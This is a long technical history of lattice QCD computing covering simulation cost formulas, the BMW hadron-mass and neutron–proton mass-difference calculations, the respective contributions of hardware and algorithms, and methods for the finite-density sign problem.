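The equations for massless quarks treat left-handed and right-handed quarks separately. This property is called chiral symmetry, and its spontaneous breaking makes pions light. Wilson's formulation violates the symmetry on any grid, and staggered quarks keep only part of it. Two newer formulations preserve a modified version of the symmetry. Overlap quarks preserve it exactly, and domain-wall quarks do so almost exactly by adding a fifth dimension to the grid. Hashimoto (2009) argued in *Lattice QCD in Collision* that physicists should use these two formulations wherever the symmetry is crucial. Physicists can then apply chiral perturbation theory at any grid spacing, without extra terms for the violation.

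Their disadvantage was the computing they needed, which Kennedy estimated in 2004 at 10 to 100 times that of staggered simulations. The new algorithms reduced this too, and by 2008 Jansen found that domain-wall quarks needed only moderately more computing than Wilson quarks. Computing limited what groups could simulate. In Onogi's list of projects, the overlap simulations had boxes 2 fm across and a single lattice spacing for each number of sea quarks, while the staggered ones had four spacings and boxes up to 3.4 fm across.

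### The new cost formula

In 2008 Jansen summarized the computing that simulations now needed as

cost in teraflop-years = k × (20 MeV ÷ m_q)^(1 to 2) × (L/3 fm)^(4 to 5) × (0.1 fm/a)^(4 to 6).

The factor k is about 1 for Wilson quarks with the new algorithms and about 0.01 for staggered quarks. Jansen warned that the exponents were uncertain and only a guideline. The corresponding exponents in the Berlin formula were 3, 5 and 7.

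Giusti gave more definite values from runs with Lüscher's algorithm. For 1,000 configurations with improved Wilson quarks, k is 0.5, and the exponents are 1 for the quark mass, 5 for the box and 6 for the spacing. The table compares Giusti's formula with the Berlin formula for a 3 fm box and a spacing of 0.1 fm, and adds a column with Jansen's upper exponent for the quark mass. The conversion between columns assumes that the light-quark mass is 3.5 MeV in nature and is proportional to the square of m_π/m_ρ.

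| m_π/m_ρ | Quark mass | Berlin 2001 (teraflop-years) | New, exponent 1 | New, exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 39 MeV | 2.8 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 17 MeV | 32 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 10 MeV | 180 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 0.18 (nature) | 3.5 MeV | 3,800 | 2.9 | 16 |

At a ratio of 0.6, which simulations had already reached in 2001, the new algorithms' smaller prefactor cut the computing needed by a factor of 10 to 20. Their smaller exponent matters more for light quarks. Going from 0.6 to nature's ratio multiplies the work by about 1,400 in the Berlin formula, but by only 11 or 120 in the new formulas.

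The lower rows are extrapolations, as in 2001, because the runs behind the new formula used quark masses no lower than about a quarter of the strange quark's. Urbach and colleagues' data were consistent with an exponent of 2 but could not rule out the old value of 3. Hashimoto still quoted an exponent of 2 to 3 in 2009.

### The light-hadron spectrum of 2008

The Budapest–Marseille–Wuppertal (BMW) collaboration used the new methods to calculate the masses of the light hadrons with all three light sea quarks. In *Ab-initio Determination of Light Hadron Masses*, Dürr, Fodor and colleagues (2009) describe runs at lattice spacings of about 0.125, 0.085 and 0.065 fm, with pions as light as 190 MeV. The boxes were at least about four times as wide as the pion's range, and up to 4 fm across. The group used improved Wilson quarks on links smoothed six times. In an earlier test of this formulation,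 masses differed from their continuum values by less than about 1 per cent even at the coarsest spacing.

The group analysed each hadron in 432 ways, varying the fit ranges and the extrapolations, and took the spread of the results as the systematic error. It used the pion, kaon and Ξ masses as inputs. The table gives the difference between the other calculated masses and the measured ones, with statistical and systematic errors combined.

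| Particle | Difference from experiment (per cent) |
|---|---|
| ρ meson | 0.0 ± 4.1 |
| K* meson | +1.3 ± 1.6 |
| Proton and neutron (average) | −0.3 ± 3.5 |
| Λ baryon | −0.2 ± 1.4 |
| Σ baryon | −1.8 ± 2.0 |
| Δ baryon | +1.3 ± 9.3 |
| Σ* baryon | +3.0 ± 4.2 |
| Ξ* baryon | +2.1 ± 2.0 |
| Ω baryon | +0.2 ± 1.5 |

This agreement was stronger evidence than GF11's in 1993, although the errors were still large for some particles. In units of the Ξ mass, the quenched CP-PACS results put the rho mass roughly 10 per cent too high and the K* mass 5 per cent too high. The BMW results disfavoured shifts of that size by a little over two standard errors each. The errors also now covered the extrapolations in lattice spacing, box size and quark mass, and there was no longer an uncontrolled error from quenching.

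Jansen called the calculation a first benchmark, but wanted at least one other group to repeat it, preferably with a different formulation. When he compared proton masses from many groups, they looked consistent, but the same comparison for the pion's decay constant showed a scatter that he found "rather scary" and could not explain.

Meanwhile, the Japanese PACS-CS collaboration had used a version of Lüscher's domain-decomposed HMC to reach pion masses of about 160 MeV, but at only one lattice spacing (*Light Hadron Masses and Decay Constants*, 2009). By 2010 the BMW group had run simulations on both sides of the physical point, so it no longer had to extrapolate to the real quark masses. *Lattice QCD at the physical point* (Dürr, Fodor and colleagues, 2010) reports simulations at five lattice spacings, with pion masses down to 120 MeV.

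### The neutron–proton mass difference

The neutron is 1.29 MeV, or 0.14 per cent, heavier than the proton. If it were lighter than the proton, ordinary hydrogen would be unstable. The 2008 calculation could not determine this difference, because it gave the up and down quarks the same mass and left out electromagnetism.

The BMW group added both effects, along with charm sea quarks. *Ab initio calculation of the neutron-proton mass difference* (Borsanyi, Durr and colleagues, 2014) reported a difference of 1.5 ± 0.3 MeV, five standard deviations above zero. The heavier down quark contributes about +2.5 MeV and electromagnetism about −1.0 MeV. The error is about a hundredth of the 2008 error on the proton mass, largely because most errors affect both particles equally and cancel in the difference.

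Romiti (2022), in *The neutron-proton mass difference*, calculated the difference separately using another collaboration's configurations and a different method, an expansion to first order in the quark mass difference and the electromagnetic coupling. The result, 1.73 ± 0.69 MeV, agrees, but its error is more than twice as large.

### How the forecasts turned out

Wilson's 1989 forecast was much too pessimistic about hardware. The machines of 2008 ran at a few hundred teraflops rather than exaflops. They were a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of times faster than those available in 1989, far short of the factor of 10⁸ he thought necessary. He was right that the field also needed spectacular advances in algorithms.

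The Berlin formula greatly overestimates the computing needed for the BMW group's run with the lightest pions. The run used a grid of 48³ × 64 points spaced 0.085 fm apart and produced about 150 usable configurations. The Berlin formula gives about 1,300 teraflop-years, or 25 years on a machine sustaining 50 teraflops. Giusti's formula gives about 3 teraflop-years, or three weeks on the same machine. Both formulas leave out the strange sea quark.

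The Berlin panellists extrapolated from the performance of existing programs, so they in effect assumed that the algorithm, and with it the exponent of the quark mass, would stay the same. Parts of a better algorithm already existed, including the 1992 scheme for separate step sizes and Hasenbusch's splitting. But in August 2001 the only evidence for the splitting was a twofold gain in a toy model, and nobody had shown how much the two methods gained together.

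The forecasts were reasonably accurate for the algorithm they assumed. The comparisons of 2004 and 2005 confirmed that plain HMC slowed down sharply as quarks got lighter, and Gottlieb was right that staggered quarks would need far less computing. Wittig had warned that physicists knew little about how long hadron masses stay correlated from one configuration to the next, and the new estimates of computing time relied on the same substitute, the average over the smallest squares of the lattice.

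The panel was also mostly right about large boxes and fine grids. Jansen wrote in 2008 that boxes over 4 fm across or grid spacings below 0.05 fm were still beyond the available machines. Halving the spacing in a box of fixed size multiplied the work by 128 in the Berlin formula and by 16 to 64 in Jansen's.

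## How much came from hardware and how much from algorithms

By 2010 physicists could simulate sea quarks at their natural masses, which in 2001 had seemed decades away. They disagreed about how much hardware and algorithms had each contributed to progress over the longer run. In 1997 de Forcrand wrote that progress in algorithms since 1980 had been "as impressive as in hardware". In 2003 Gellrich and colleagues reported that hardware had improved by orders of magnitude more than algorithms since 1987. The two assessments measured progress from different years, and the size of an algorithmic gain also depends on the calculation used to measure it.

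### What to hold fixed

The time a calculation takes is

time = operations needed ÷ useful operations per second.

The hardware gain is the growth in useful operations per second. The algorithmic gain is the fall in the number of operations needed for the same result at the same accuracy. A better formulation of QCD on the grid can also save operations, by making a coarser grid accurate enough. The three effects multiply:

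total gain = hardware gain × algorithmic gain × formulation gain.

Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply, so it is natural to compare them in powers of ten. If hardware speeds up a computation by a factor of 1,000 and algorithms by a factor of 10, hardware has contributed three of the four powers of ten.

Measuring an algorithmic gain requires comparing calculations of the same observable at the same quark masses, box size, lattice spacing and statistical error. For a formulation gain, the lattice spacing can differ, but the error remaining after the continuum limit must be the same, which is harder to check. For example, staggered quarks needed far less computing than Wilson quarks, but critics of rooting doubted that the two formulations had the same continuum limit.

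A better formulation can also take more work at each grid point. DeGrand estimated in 1996 that improved actions had cut the computation for gluons alone by a factor of a few hundred, enough to move it from supercomputers to large workstations. For light quarks, doubling the spacing would cut the computation by a factor of 64, but the improved quark actions needed 8 to 10 times as much computation as standard staggered quarks. The net gain would be a factor of only 6 to 8.

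### Algorithms from 1980 to 2002

Gellrich and colleagues took their comparison from LATFOR, an association of German lattice groups. Each improvement in algorithms had been fairly small, but together they had made simulations 20 times faster in the 15 years since 1987, doubling their speed about every three and a half years. The comparison also showed that the custom-built APE computers improved at the same rate as commercial supercomputers, although they gave physicists more computing for their money.

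Hybrid Monte Carlo (HMC) appeared in 1987, so a comparison that starts in that year leaves out the gain from inventing it. De Forcrand's period includes that gain. He estimates that the work for one independent configuration grows as V² × m_q⁻² when a program updates one link at a time, and as V^(5/4) × m_q^(−7/2) with HMC, where V is the number of grid points and m_q is the quark mass. At a fixed quark mass, HMC's advantage therefore grows as V^(3/4), which makes it about 110 times larger on a grid of 32³ × 64 points than on one of 8⁴ points. Tests on the small grids of the early 1980s would have shown little of this gain.

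De Forcrand's praise applied mainly to simulations with sea quarks. He described quenched algorithms as stagnant, and most calculations in the 1990s were quenched, so nearly all of their recent improvement had come from hardware.

### Tenfold every five years

Hashimoto reported in 2009 that computing power had grown about tenfold every five years (a doubling every 18 months) for 25 to 30 years, with no sign of slowing. The speeds of lattice programs suggest that growth continued at nearly this rate. Columbia's 256-processor machine sustained 6.7 gigaflops in 1989. According to *Lattice Gauge Theories at the Energy Frontier* (2013), USQCD, the collaboration that coordinates lattice research in the United States, expected to sustain about 300 teraflops in 2013. In 2024 Christ reported 16 petaflops on part of Frontier. Speed therefore rose by a factor of 2.4 million from 1989 to 2024, or roughly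 tenfold every five and a half years. The speeds are not strictly comparable, because the 2013 figure is a national total over several machines and the 2024 figure covers less than a quarter of one shared machine.

Some of this growth came from larger budgets. *Lattice Field Theory*, a review from 2000, saw no obstacle to machines of several teraflops "except money". The speed of Columbia's computers rose about 16,000-fold between the 16-processor machine of 1985 and a QCDOC with 12,288 processors twenty years later (comparing peak speed for the first with sustained speed for the second). Without adjusting for inflation, the price of a megaflop fell by a factor of about 540, and spending rose by a factor of 29, to roughly $4.4 million. Higher spending therefore accounted for about a third of the increase in speed on a logarithmic scale.

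### The same algorithms, measured at different quark masses

Reviews differ widely on the gain from the algorithms introduced after 2001. Onogi gave a factor of 20 to 30. Giusti's 2006 formula for the computation a simulation needs has a prefactor roughly a hundredth of the one in the Berlin formula.

One can calculate the gain by dividing one formula by the other, but the prefactors as first published, 2.8 and 0.05, are not directly comparable. Giusti's is for 100 configurations instead of 1,000, and the two formulas take different quark masses as their reference point. With both set to 1,000 configurations, and the quark mass converted to m_π/m_ρ as in the earlier comparison, the ratio is

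algorithmic gain ≈ 1.4 × (m_ρ/m_π)⁴ × (0.1 fm/a).

The box size cancels because both formulas contain its fifth power. Giusti's formula assumes the computation grows as 1/m_q. If it grows as 1/m_q², the upper end of Jansen's range, the gain is 7.6 × (m_ρ/m_π)² × (0.1 fm/a). The table gives both versions for a spacing of 0.1 fm.

| m_π/m_ρ | Gain if new cost grows as 1/m_q | Gain if new cost grows as 1/m_q² |
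|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 11 | 21 |
| 0.4 | 55 | 48 |
| 0.3 | 170 | 85 |
| 0.18 (nature) | 1,300 | 240 |

At Hashimoto's rate, hardware gained a factor of 10 in the same five years. Algorithms therefore gained about as much as hardware, or twice as much, for the heavy quarks of 2001, and 24 to 130 times as much at the physical point. Onogi's factor of 20 to 30 fits a ratio of 0.5 to 0.6, near the heavy end of the table.

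The bottom row divides one extrapolation by another, since nobody had run either generation of algorithms at the physical point. The result depends heavily on how fast the computation needed by the older algorithms grew as the pion mass fell. If it grew only as the fourth power of 1/m_π, as in one of the tests by Farchioni and colleagues, the gain at the physical point would be a factor of between 21 and 120, and the lower figure would be the same at every quark mass.

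Direct comparisons suggest that the gain rises as quarks get lighter. In tests by Urbach and colleagues, the saving in applications of the quark matrix M rose from a factor of about 2 to about 7 as the pion mass fell by 27 per cent. The saving therefore grew roughly as the inverse fourth power of the pion mass, as in the formula above. But this estimate uses only two masses, and the plain HMC figure for the heavier one has an error of more than 40 per cent.

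These algorithms helped much less with fine grids. The computation required had grown as 1/a⁷, where a is the grid spacing, and now grows as 1/a⁶, so halving the spacing only doubles the gain. Groups now simulate quarks at their natural masses and put most of their additional computing into finer grids (Boyle 2024, *Advances in algorithms for solvers and gauge generation*).

The speedup from multigrid, which arrived later, also depends on the quark mass. At the strange quark's mass, Grebe found it only about twice as fast as a standard solver on coarse grids. For light quarks, it is nearly ten times as fast. Aarts and colleagues report that multigrid solvers made one European simulation program ten times faster with light, strange and charm quarks all at their natural masses. Boyle notes that multigrid works well for Wilson quarks but remains difficult for staggered and domain-wall quarks,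 so two groups with the same machine and target can get quite different speedups from it.

### One benchmark on two machines

Joó, Jung and colleagues (2019) give an unusually clean comparison in *Status and Future Perspectives for Lattice Gauge Theory Calculations to the Exascale*. They timed a single HMC path with an old and a new version of the program, running each version on both Titan and its successor Summit at Oak Ridge. The grid had 64³ × 128 points and the pion mass was 172 MeV. The new version used multigrid, split the determinant differently, followed the path with fewer solves and started each solve from a guess based on earlier solutions.

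| | Titan | Summit |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 4,006 seconds on 1,024 GPUs | 1,878 seconds on 128 GPUs |
| New program | 974 seconds on 512 GPUs | 439 seconds on 128 GPUs |

Measured in GPU-seconds, the gain was 17-fold from the new machine alone and 8.2-fold from the new program alone. If these gains were independent, together they would give a factor of 140, but Joó and colleagues measured 73. The contribution of each therefore depends on which is counted first. If the machine is counted first, it contributes a factor of 17 and the program 4.3, whereas if the program is counted first, it contributes 8.2 and the machine 8.9. On a logarithmic scale, the program's share of the total gain is about a third in the first case and half in the second.

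The gains probably overlap because both changes reduced the same bottleneck, the exchange of data between GPUs. With the old program on Titan, 1,024 GPUs spent much of their time exchanging data about small blocks of the grid. Moving to Summit cut the number of GPUs to 128. The new program could use no more than 512 on Titan, because its coarsest grid had too few points to spread over more. The figures do not show how much more computing a group got for its money, because they compare individual GPUs, and Summit's were newer and more powerful.

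### Gains that fit neither category

Better software can speed up a calculation without a new machine or a new algorithm. *A Framework for Lattice QCD Calculations on GPUs* (2014) gives an example from the Blue Waters supercomputer. Moving only the linear solvers to 128 GPUs generated configurations about 2.2 times as fast as ordinary processors did. The rest of the program still ran on ordinary processors and now took up most of the time. Moving that part to the GPUs as well raised the factor to 11. This second step cut computing time by a factor of five on the same machine and with the same solver library. It still counts as a hardware gain under the definitions above, because it raised the number of useful operations per second.

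Counting operations can even make an improvement look like a loss. A link matrix contains 18 numbers, but they are not independent, so a program can store 12 or even 8 of them and calculate the rest when it needs them. This takes more operations but saves time if the processor would otherwise be waiting for data, as it usually is in lattice QCD. By operation count, the algorithm now looks worse and the machine faster. How much one improvement helps also depends on which others are already in place. Grebe points out that this trick stops helping when a solver handles many sources at once, because the solver then spends little time reading link matrices.

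Physicists also chose machines and algorithms to suit each other. The QCDSP and QCDOC networks matched the communication pattern of the solvers then in use. In a review, Boyle favours algorithms that break the grid into blocks and exchange less data for current machines, where connections between nodes have improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. A method that needs more arithmetic but less communication could therefore be a good choice on Frontier and a poor one on QCDOC.

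### Did algorithms match hardware?

Several prominent lattice physicists attribute much of the field's progress to algorithms. In 2008 Jansen listed algorithms, machines and better formulations as the reasons for the recent breakthrough, and called algorithms the "major factor". USQCD wrote in 2013 that new algorithms had been "at least as important" as hardware over time. Joó and colleagues wrote that the field's scientific output had "far exceeded" what faster hardware alone would have produced. Boyle says the gains from algorithms over several decades are at least comparable to those from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

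Jansen supported his judgement with measurements of the computing required, but these covered only a short period in which algorithms improved unusually fast. The broader statements are given without a calculation. Some also appear in planning documents from a field whose funding could depend on the answer. *Lattice QCD and the Computational Frontier* (2022) warns that without continued funding for algorithms and software, the field would lose an opportunity comparable to the gains from faster computers.

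By a rough count, hardware has contributed more than algorithms since 1987. Algorithmic improvements gave a factor of 20 up to 2002, 20 to 30 from the algorithms that followed, and 10 from multigrid, which multiply to 4,000 to 6,000. Computing power grew tenfold every five to five and a half years, which gives a factor of between 10 million and 60 million over the 39 years to 2026. Algorithms therefore supplied about a third of the powers of ten in the combined gain. The algorithmic total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because its three factors come from different programs and quark masses.

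The total gains from algorithms and hardware become similar after two changes to the accounting. The first is to use the algorithmic gain at the physical point, a factor of 240 to 1,300, instead of 20 to 30. This raises the algorithmic total to between 50,000 and 260,000. The second is to measure the hardware gain for a fixed budget. That gain is about 100,000 if larger budgets supplied a third of the powers of ten throughout, as they did for the Columbia machines up to QCDOC. Algorithms then contributed about as much as hardware to light-quark simulations on a fixed budget. The contributions are not comparable for the heavy quarks of the 1990s, or when hardware is measured by the total computing available to the field.

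Hardware also improved more predictably than algorithms. USQCD noted that algorithms improve less smoothly than machines, so it based its 2013 estimates of future computing needs on its existing programs. The Berlin panel had done the same in 2001.

The most important calculations needed both faster hardware and better algorithms. The earlier estimate for the BMW group's run with the lightest pions assumed a machine sustaining 50 teraflops. The table extends that estimate to a machine as fast as CP-PACS.

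| | 0.3 teraflops | 50 teraflops |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms of 2001 | 4,300 years | 25 years |
| Algorithms of 2006 | 10 years | 3 weeks |

With only the faster machine or only the better algorithms, this one set of configurations would have taken ten years or more, and the group needed many such sets.

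## The sign problem and other exponential costs, 1983–2026

Halving the lattice spacing or the quark mass multiplies the amount of computation by a fixed factor, so faster machines and better algorithms can eventually make up for it. Some lattice calculations are harder because the computation they require grows exponentially with the size of the box or with the time a particle travels. The best-known examples involve matter with more quarks than antiquarks, such as the interior of a neutron star. The weights in these calculations are complex numbers that nearly cancel, which physicists call the sign problem.

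### Adding net matter

The simulations described so far contain equal numbers of quarks and antiquarks on average. To create an excess of quarks, physicists introduce a chemical potential μ, which multiplies the weight of a state with n more quarks than antiquarks by exp(μn/T), where T is the temperature. They usually quote the baryon chemical potential μ_B, which equals 3μ because a baryon contains three quarks. At low temperature, nuclear matter appears when μ_B comes close to the mass of a nucleon (a proton or neutron), about 940 MeV. The temperature is T = 1/(N_t a), where N_t is the number of grid points in the time direction and a is the grid spacing. An inverse femtometre corresponds to 197 MeV.

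Physicists have known since 1983 how to put μ on the grid. In the quark matrix M, they multiply each step forward in time by exp(aμ) and each step backward by exp(−aμ). On any configuration, the determinant then satisfies

[det M(μ)]* = det M(−μ*),

where the star means complex conjugation. At μ = 0 the two sides contain the same determinant, so it is real, and its square, which is the weight for two quarks of equal mass, is never negative. At any other real μ, the right-hand side is a different determinant, and det M(μ) is in general complex. If μ is imaginary, −μ* equals μ and the determinant is real again.

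The imaginary parts of the weights cancel in the full average because each configuration has a partner with the conjugate weight. The real parts can still be negative, so ordinary sampling fails. De Forcrand (2010), in *Simulating QCD at finite density*, called the problem inevitable. If all the weights were real and positive, adding a heavy quark would take the same energy as adding a heavy antiquark, but these energies differ in matter that already has an excess of quarks.

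### How the cost grows

A program can still sample configurations by writing the determinant as |det M| exp(iθ), using the absolute value as the weight and treating the phase as part of the observable:

⟨O⟩ = ⟨O exp(iθ)⟩₀ ÷ ⟨exp(iθ)⟩₀.

The subscript 0 means an average over configurations sampled with the absolute value. The formula is exact, but its denominator is usually tiny. It equals the sum of the true weights divided by the sum of their absolute values. Each sum has the form exp(−F/T), where F is a free energy that grows in proportion to the volume. Therefore

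⟨exp(iθ)⟩₀ = exp(−VΔf/T),

where V is now the spatial volume of the box and Δf is the difference between the two free energies per unit volume. Each phase factor has length one, so the average over N independent samples has an error of about 1/√N. A relative error ε then requires

N ≈ (1/ε²) × exp(2VΔf/T).

If the average phase is 0.1, an accuracy of 10 per cent takes about 10⁴ samples. In a box with four times the volume, the average phase is 0.1⁴, or 10⁻⁴, and the same accuracy takes about 10¹⁰ samples. A box with every side twice as long as the original's would need about 10¹⁸ samples.

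Using all the growth in computing power since 1987 for extra samples would increase the volume of the first box less than fivefold, even if configurations in larger boxes took no more work to generate. *Finite-density lattice QCD and sign problem* (2021) adds that the number of samples needed is often hard to estimate, which makes it hard to judge whether a result is valid.

Δf depends on how much real matter differs from the system the program samples. *Lattice field theories with a sign problem* (Aarts and Sexty, 2026) explains this for two light quarks. Taking the absolute value gives the up quark a chemical potential of μ and the down quark −μ. At zero temperature, this system fills with pions once μ exceeds half the pion mass, about 70 MeV. Real QCD stays empty until μ reaches about a third of the nucleon mass, or 310 MeV. Between these values, the phases have to cancel the entire effect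 of the pions. The gap widens as the pion gets lighter, so the sign problem got harder once algorithms made it practical to simulate quarks at their natural masses.

The sign problem also affects most of the conditions that physicists want to study. In *On the sign problem in dense QCD*, Hsu and Reeb (2008) separated the positive weights from the negative ones and called the problem severe wherever the ratio of the negative total to the positive total stays above zero as the simulated volume grows. They presented strong evidence that the problem is severe at almost every temperature and density, with exceptions such as zero chemical potential.

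### What Troyer and Wiese proved

*Computational complexity and fundamental limitations to fermionic quantum Monte Carlo simulations* (Troyer and Wiese, 2005) proved that solving the sign problem in general is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a positive answer in polynomial time, which grows only as a power of the problem's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

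Their strict definition of a solution applies to systems that are easy to simulate once every weight is replaced by its absolute value. A solution is an algorithm that reaches a given accuracy for the original system in a time that grows only as a power of the number of particles and of 1/T. A description without negative weights always exists, but it is not enough by itself because constructing it generally takes exponential time.

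The proof starts from a spin glass, a three-dimensional grid of spins pointing up or down, in which each pair of neighbours has a coupling of +J, −J or zero. Deciding whether any arrangement has an energy below a given bound is one of the hardest problems in NP, and the average energy at a sufficiently low temperature gives the answer. Troyer and Wiese rewrote this system with quantum spins along a different axis, which turned the random signs of the couplings into negative weights. Replacing the weights with their absolute values gives an ordinary magnet, which known algorithms simulate quickly. The signs are therefore the only source of difficulty, and a method that could handle them quickly in every system would also solve the spin glass.

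This leaves open whether the sign problem can be solved for QCD specifically. The spin glass has a separately chosen coupling for each pair of neighbours, whereas QCD has the same few parameters everywhere on the grid. Troyer and Wiese pointed to lattice models whose sign problem physicists had solved, and expected any such solution to depend on the physics of the system. Aarts and Sexty give a four-dimensional example, a gas of interacting bosons with a chemical potential. Its sign problem is severe in the usual variables, but disappears when one describes the gas by the paths of its particles. In QCD the same procedure leaves some weights negative, and nobody has found another description that removes the sign problem.

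The exponential law has exceptions. *Sign Problem in Quantum Monte Carlo Simulation* (Pan and Meng, 2022) describes models of electrons in solids whose average sign falls only as a power of the system's size at low temperature. These results depend on special properties of the models, and the free-energy argument gives no reason to expect the same of QCD.

### Extrapolating from zero density

Most results for dense matter come from simulations that avoid the sign problem. At μ_B = 0, hadrons turn into a plasma of quarks and gluons smoothly, at a temperature of about 155 MeV. Because there is no abrupt change, physicists can expand the pressure p as a Taylor series,

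p/T⁴ = c₀ + c₂(μ_B/T)² + c₄(μ_B/T)⁴ + …,

and calculate every coefficient at μ_B = 0. The odd terms vanish because matter and antimatter have the same pressure. The higher coefficients involve large cancellations, so the sign problem returns as noise that gets worse with the order of the term and the size of the box.

Another method uses imaginary chemical potentials, for which the determinant is real. Physicists simulate at several imaginary values, fit a function to the results and evaluate it at real values. The answer depends on which function they choose, because functions that fit the same data can disagree farther from it.

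Reweighting takes configurations generated at μ = 0 and multiplies each one's contribution by the ratio of the desired weight to the sampled weight, with no extrapolation. It has an overlap problem as well as the sign problem. Configurations typical of dense matter are so rare at μ = 0 that the sample contains either none or only a few, which then dominate the average.

Aarts and Sexty put the combined reach of these three methods at a μ_B of about 3T. Approximate calculations that do not use a grid predict a critical point, where the smooth transition becomes abrupt, at a μ_B of 600–700 MeV and a temperature near 100 MeV. The predicted μ_B/T is therefore 6 to 7, about twice what these methods can reach.

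Physicists have extended the range by choosing a better path for the extrapolation. *Expansion schemes for finite density QCD equation of state* (Borsányi, Fodor and colleagues, 2026) compared three paths. An ordinary Taylor series keeps the temperature fixed, so it crosses the transition as μ_B grows, and it works only up to μ_B of about 2–2.5T. A scheme that follows lines of constant baryon density divided by μ_B, in suitable units, stays on one side of the transition and reaches about 3.5T. Following lines of constant entropy density worked best, reaching μ_B of at least 500 MeV with coefficients only up to fourth order, although the test used a single, fairly coarse lattice spacing.

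### Reaching 500 MeV with millions of configurations

To test these schemes, Borsányi and colleagues used results that many of the same physicists had obtained a few months earlier without extrapolating in μ_B. Adam, Borsányi and colleagues (2026), in *Finite density lattice QCD without extrapolation*, fixed the net number of baryons in the box, B, instead of the chemical potential. The total weight of states with B net baryons is

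Z(B) = ∫ dφ/2π exp(−iφB) Z(μ_B = iφT), with φ running from 0 to 2π.

The right-hand side involves only imaginary chemical potentials. The sign problem comes from the factor exp(−iφB), which oscillates faster as B grows and makes the integral a small difference between large numbers.

The group generated between about 300,000 and 4 million configurations at each of 19 temperatures from 110 to 200 MeV, with quarks at their natural masses. The grid had only 16³ × 8 points. For every configuration, the program calculated all the eigenvalues of two matrices with 24,576 rows each, one for the light quarks and one for the strange quark. The eigenvalues give the determinant at any chemical potential. Staggered quarks require taking roots of determinants. The root of a complex number is ambiguous, but this method takes roots only of positive numbers.

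A symmetry of QCD requires the average determinant to repeat when φ increases by 2π. The simple average over 10⁴ configurations did not repeat, and increasing the number to 10⁵ and then 10⁶ barely helped. About one configuration in a thousand contributed a thousand times as much as the rest, so the sample never contained enough of these rare configurations. Adam and colleagues used the symmetry to calculate the contribution of the rare configurations from the common ones, which greatly reduced the errors.

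The results extend to a μ_B of about 500 MeV. At that point, at a temperature of 145 MeV, the box has a volume of about 20 fm³ and contains about five net baryons, a density roughly one and a half times that of an atomic nucleus. At 140 MeV, the temperature with the most configurations, the error reached 100 per cent at six baryons.

Simulating a larger box at the same density would take much more computation. Cancellations reduce the signal by a factor of 160 with five baryons, and by a factor of 360,000 with ten baryons in twice the volume. The signal is therefore 2,250 times weaker relative to the noise, and recovering the same accuracy would take about 5 million times as many samples. With the same number of samples, doubling the volume roughly halves the density the method can reach.

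The group also used only one value of N_t, so it did not take the continuum limit. Finer grids should not make the cancellations much worse, but the work needed to find the eigenvalues grows as about the ninth power of N_t. Going from 8 to 12 grid points in the time direction would multiply that work by nearly 40.

### Complex Langevin dynamics

In 1983 Giorgio Parisi and John Klauder independently proposed a method that does not treat the weights as probabilities. It builds on Langevin dynamics, in which a field φ changes in a fictitious time τ according to

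dφ/dτ = −∂S/∂φ + random noise.

If the action S is real, the field eventually visits each value with a probability proportional to exp(−S). If S is complex, the first term, called the drift, pushes the field into the complex plane, and the program averages the observable along the field's path. Under certain conditions, this average gives the same answer as the original integral, however severe the sign problem is.

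The method can also converge to a wrong answer with no visible error, even in toy models with a mild sign problem. Theorists have traced these failures mainly to paths that move too far into the complex plane or too close to points where the weight is zero. For QCD, a 2013 technique called gauge cooling keeps the link matrices closer to their ordinary values by redefining colours at each grid point, which leaves the physics unchanged.

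Mandl, Sexty and Unterhuber reported the first complex Langevin simulations of hot QCD at finite density with a pion of natural mass in *Finite-density equation of state of hot QCD using the complex Langevin equation* (2026). They included four kinds of sea quark, took the continuum limit from grids with 10, 12 and 16 points in time, and checked that larger boxes gave the same results. They applied 16 rounds of gauge cooling after every Langevin step and discarded configurations that had moved too far from ordinary link matrices.

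The simulations covered temperatures from 260 to 600 MeV and μ_B up to about 10T, with densities more than 400 times that of a nucleus. Each run needed only hundreds to about a thousand configurations, whereas Adam and colleagues used millions. At small μ_B, the results agreed with an extrapolation from conventional simulations and with pencil-and-paper calculations for very hot matter. At the highest densities, there are no independent lattice results to compare with, so confidence in the results depends on the internal checks.

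The lowest temperature, 260 MeV (about 3 trillion kelvin), is well above the transition and far above the temperature inside a neutron star. At lower temperatures the solver needs many more iterations. The determinant can also approach zero, where the drift becomes infinite. In *Equation of state of hot and dense QCD* (2026), Mandl, Sexty and Unterhuber later identified these infinities as the main barrier. A faster computer would help with the iterations but would not remove the infinities.

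| Method | Largest μ_B | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor series at fixed temperature | 2–2.5T | Noise in high orders, and the path crosses the transition |
| Lines of constant density divided by μ_B | About 3.5T | Relies on extrapolation |
| Lines of constant entropy density | At least 500 MeV | Relies on extrapolation, tested at one spacing |
| Fixed number of baryons | About 500 MeV | Box of about 20 fm³, one value of N_t |
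| Complex Langevin dynamics | About 10T | Temperatures of 260 MeV and above |

Other proposals are at an earlier stage. One shifts the path of integration into the complex plane, to places where the phase varies less, but finding the shift takes a lot of computation. Theorists have shown that, for many values of the coupling in one two-dimensional theory, no such shift can remove the sign problem completely. Tensor networks sum directly instead of sampling at random, which replaces the sign problem with a large demand for memory. Physicists have applied them to four-dimensional QCD only in the limit of very coarse grids.

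### Quantum computers

The sign problem is worst when physicists want to follow events in real time, such as the aftermath of a collision between nuclei. The weight is then exp(iS), a pure phase. Methods such as complex Langevin dynamics can follow simpler theories for a few oscillations at most. A quantum computer represents the state of the fields directly and evolves it, so it does not need to sample weights. Davoudi (2026), in *Quantum Simulation of Gauge Theories for Particle and Nuclear Physics*, explains that the resources needed for this evolution grow only as a power of the system's size.

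Before a quantum computer can simulate evolution in time, it has to prepare the initial state, such as a nucleus or hot, dense matter. Davoudi notes that nobody has proved that quantum computers have an advantage in preparing states in general. Mapping the properties of dense matter in equilibrium depends on this step, so fast evolution alone would not be enough. She also writes that there is still no complete estimate of the resources needed for QCD.

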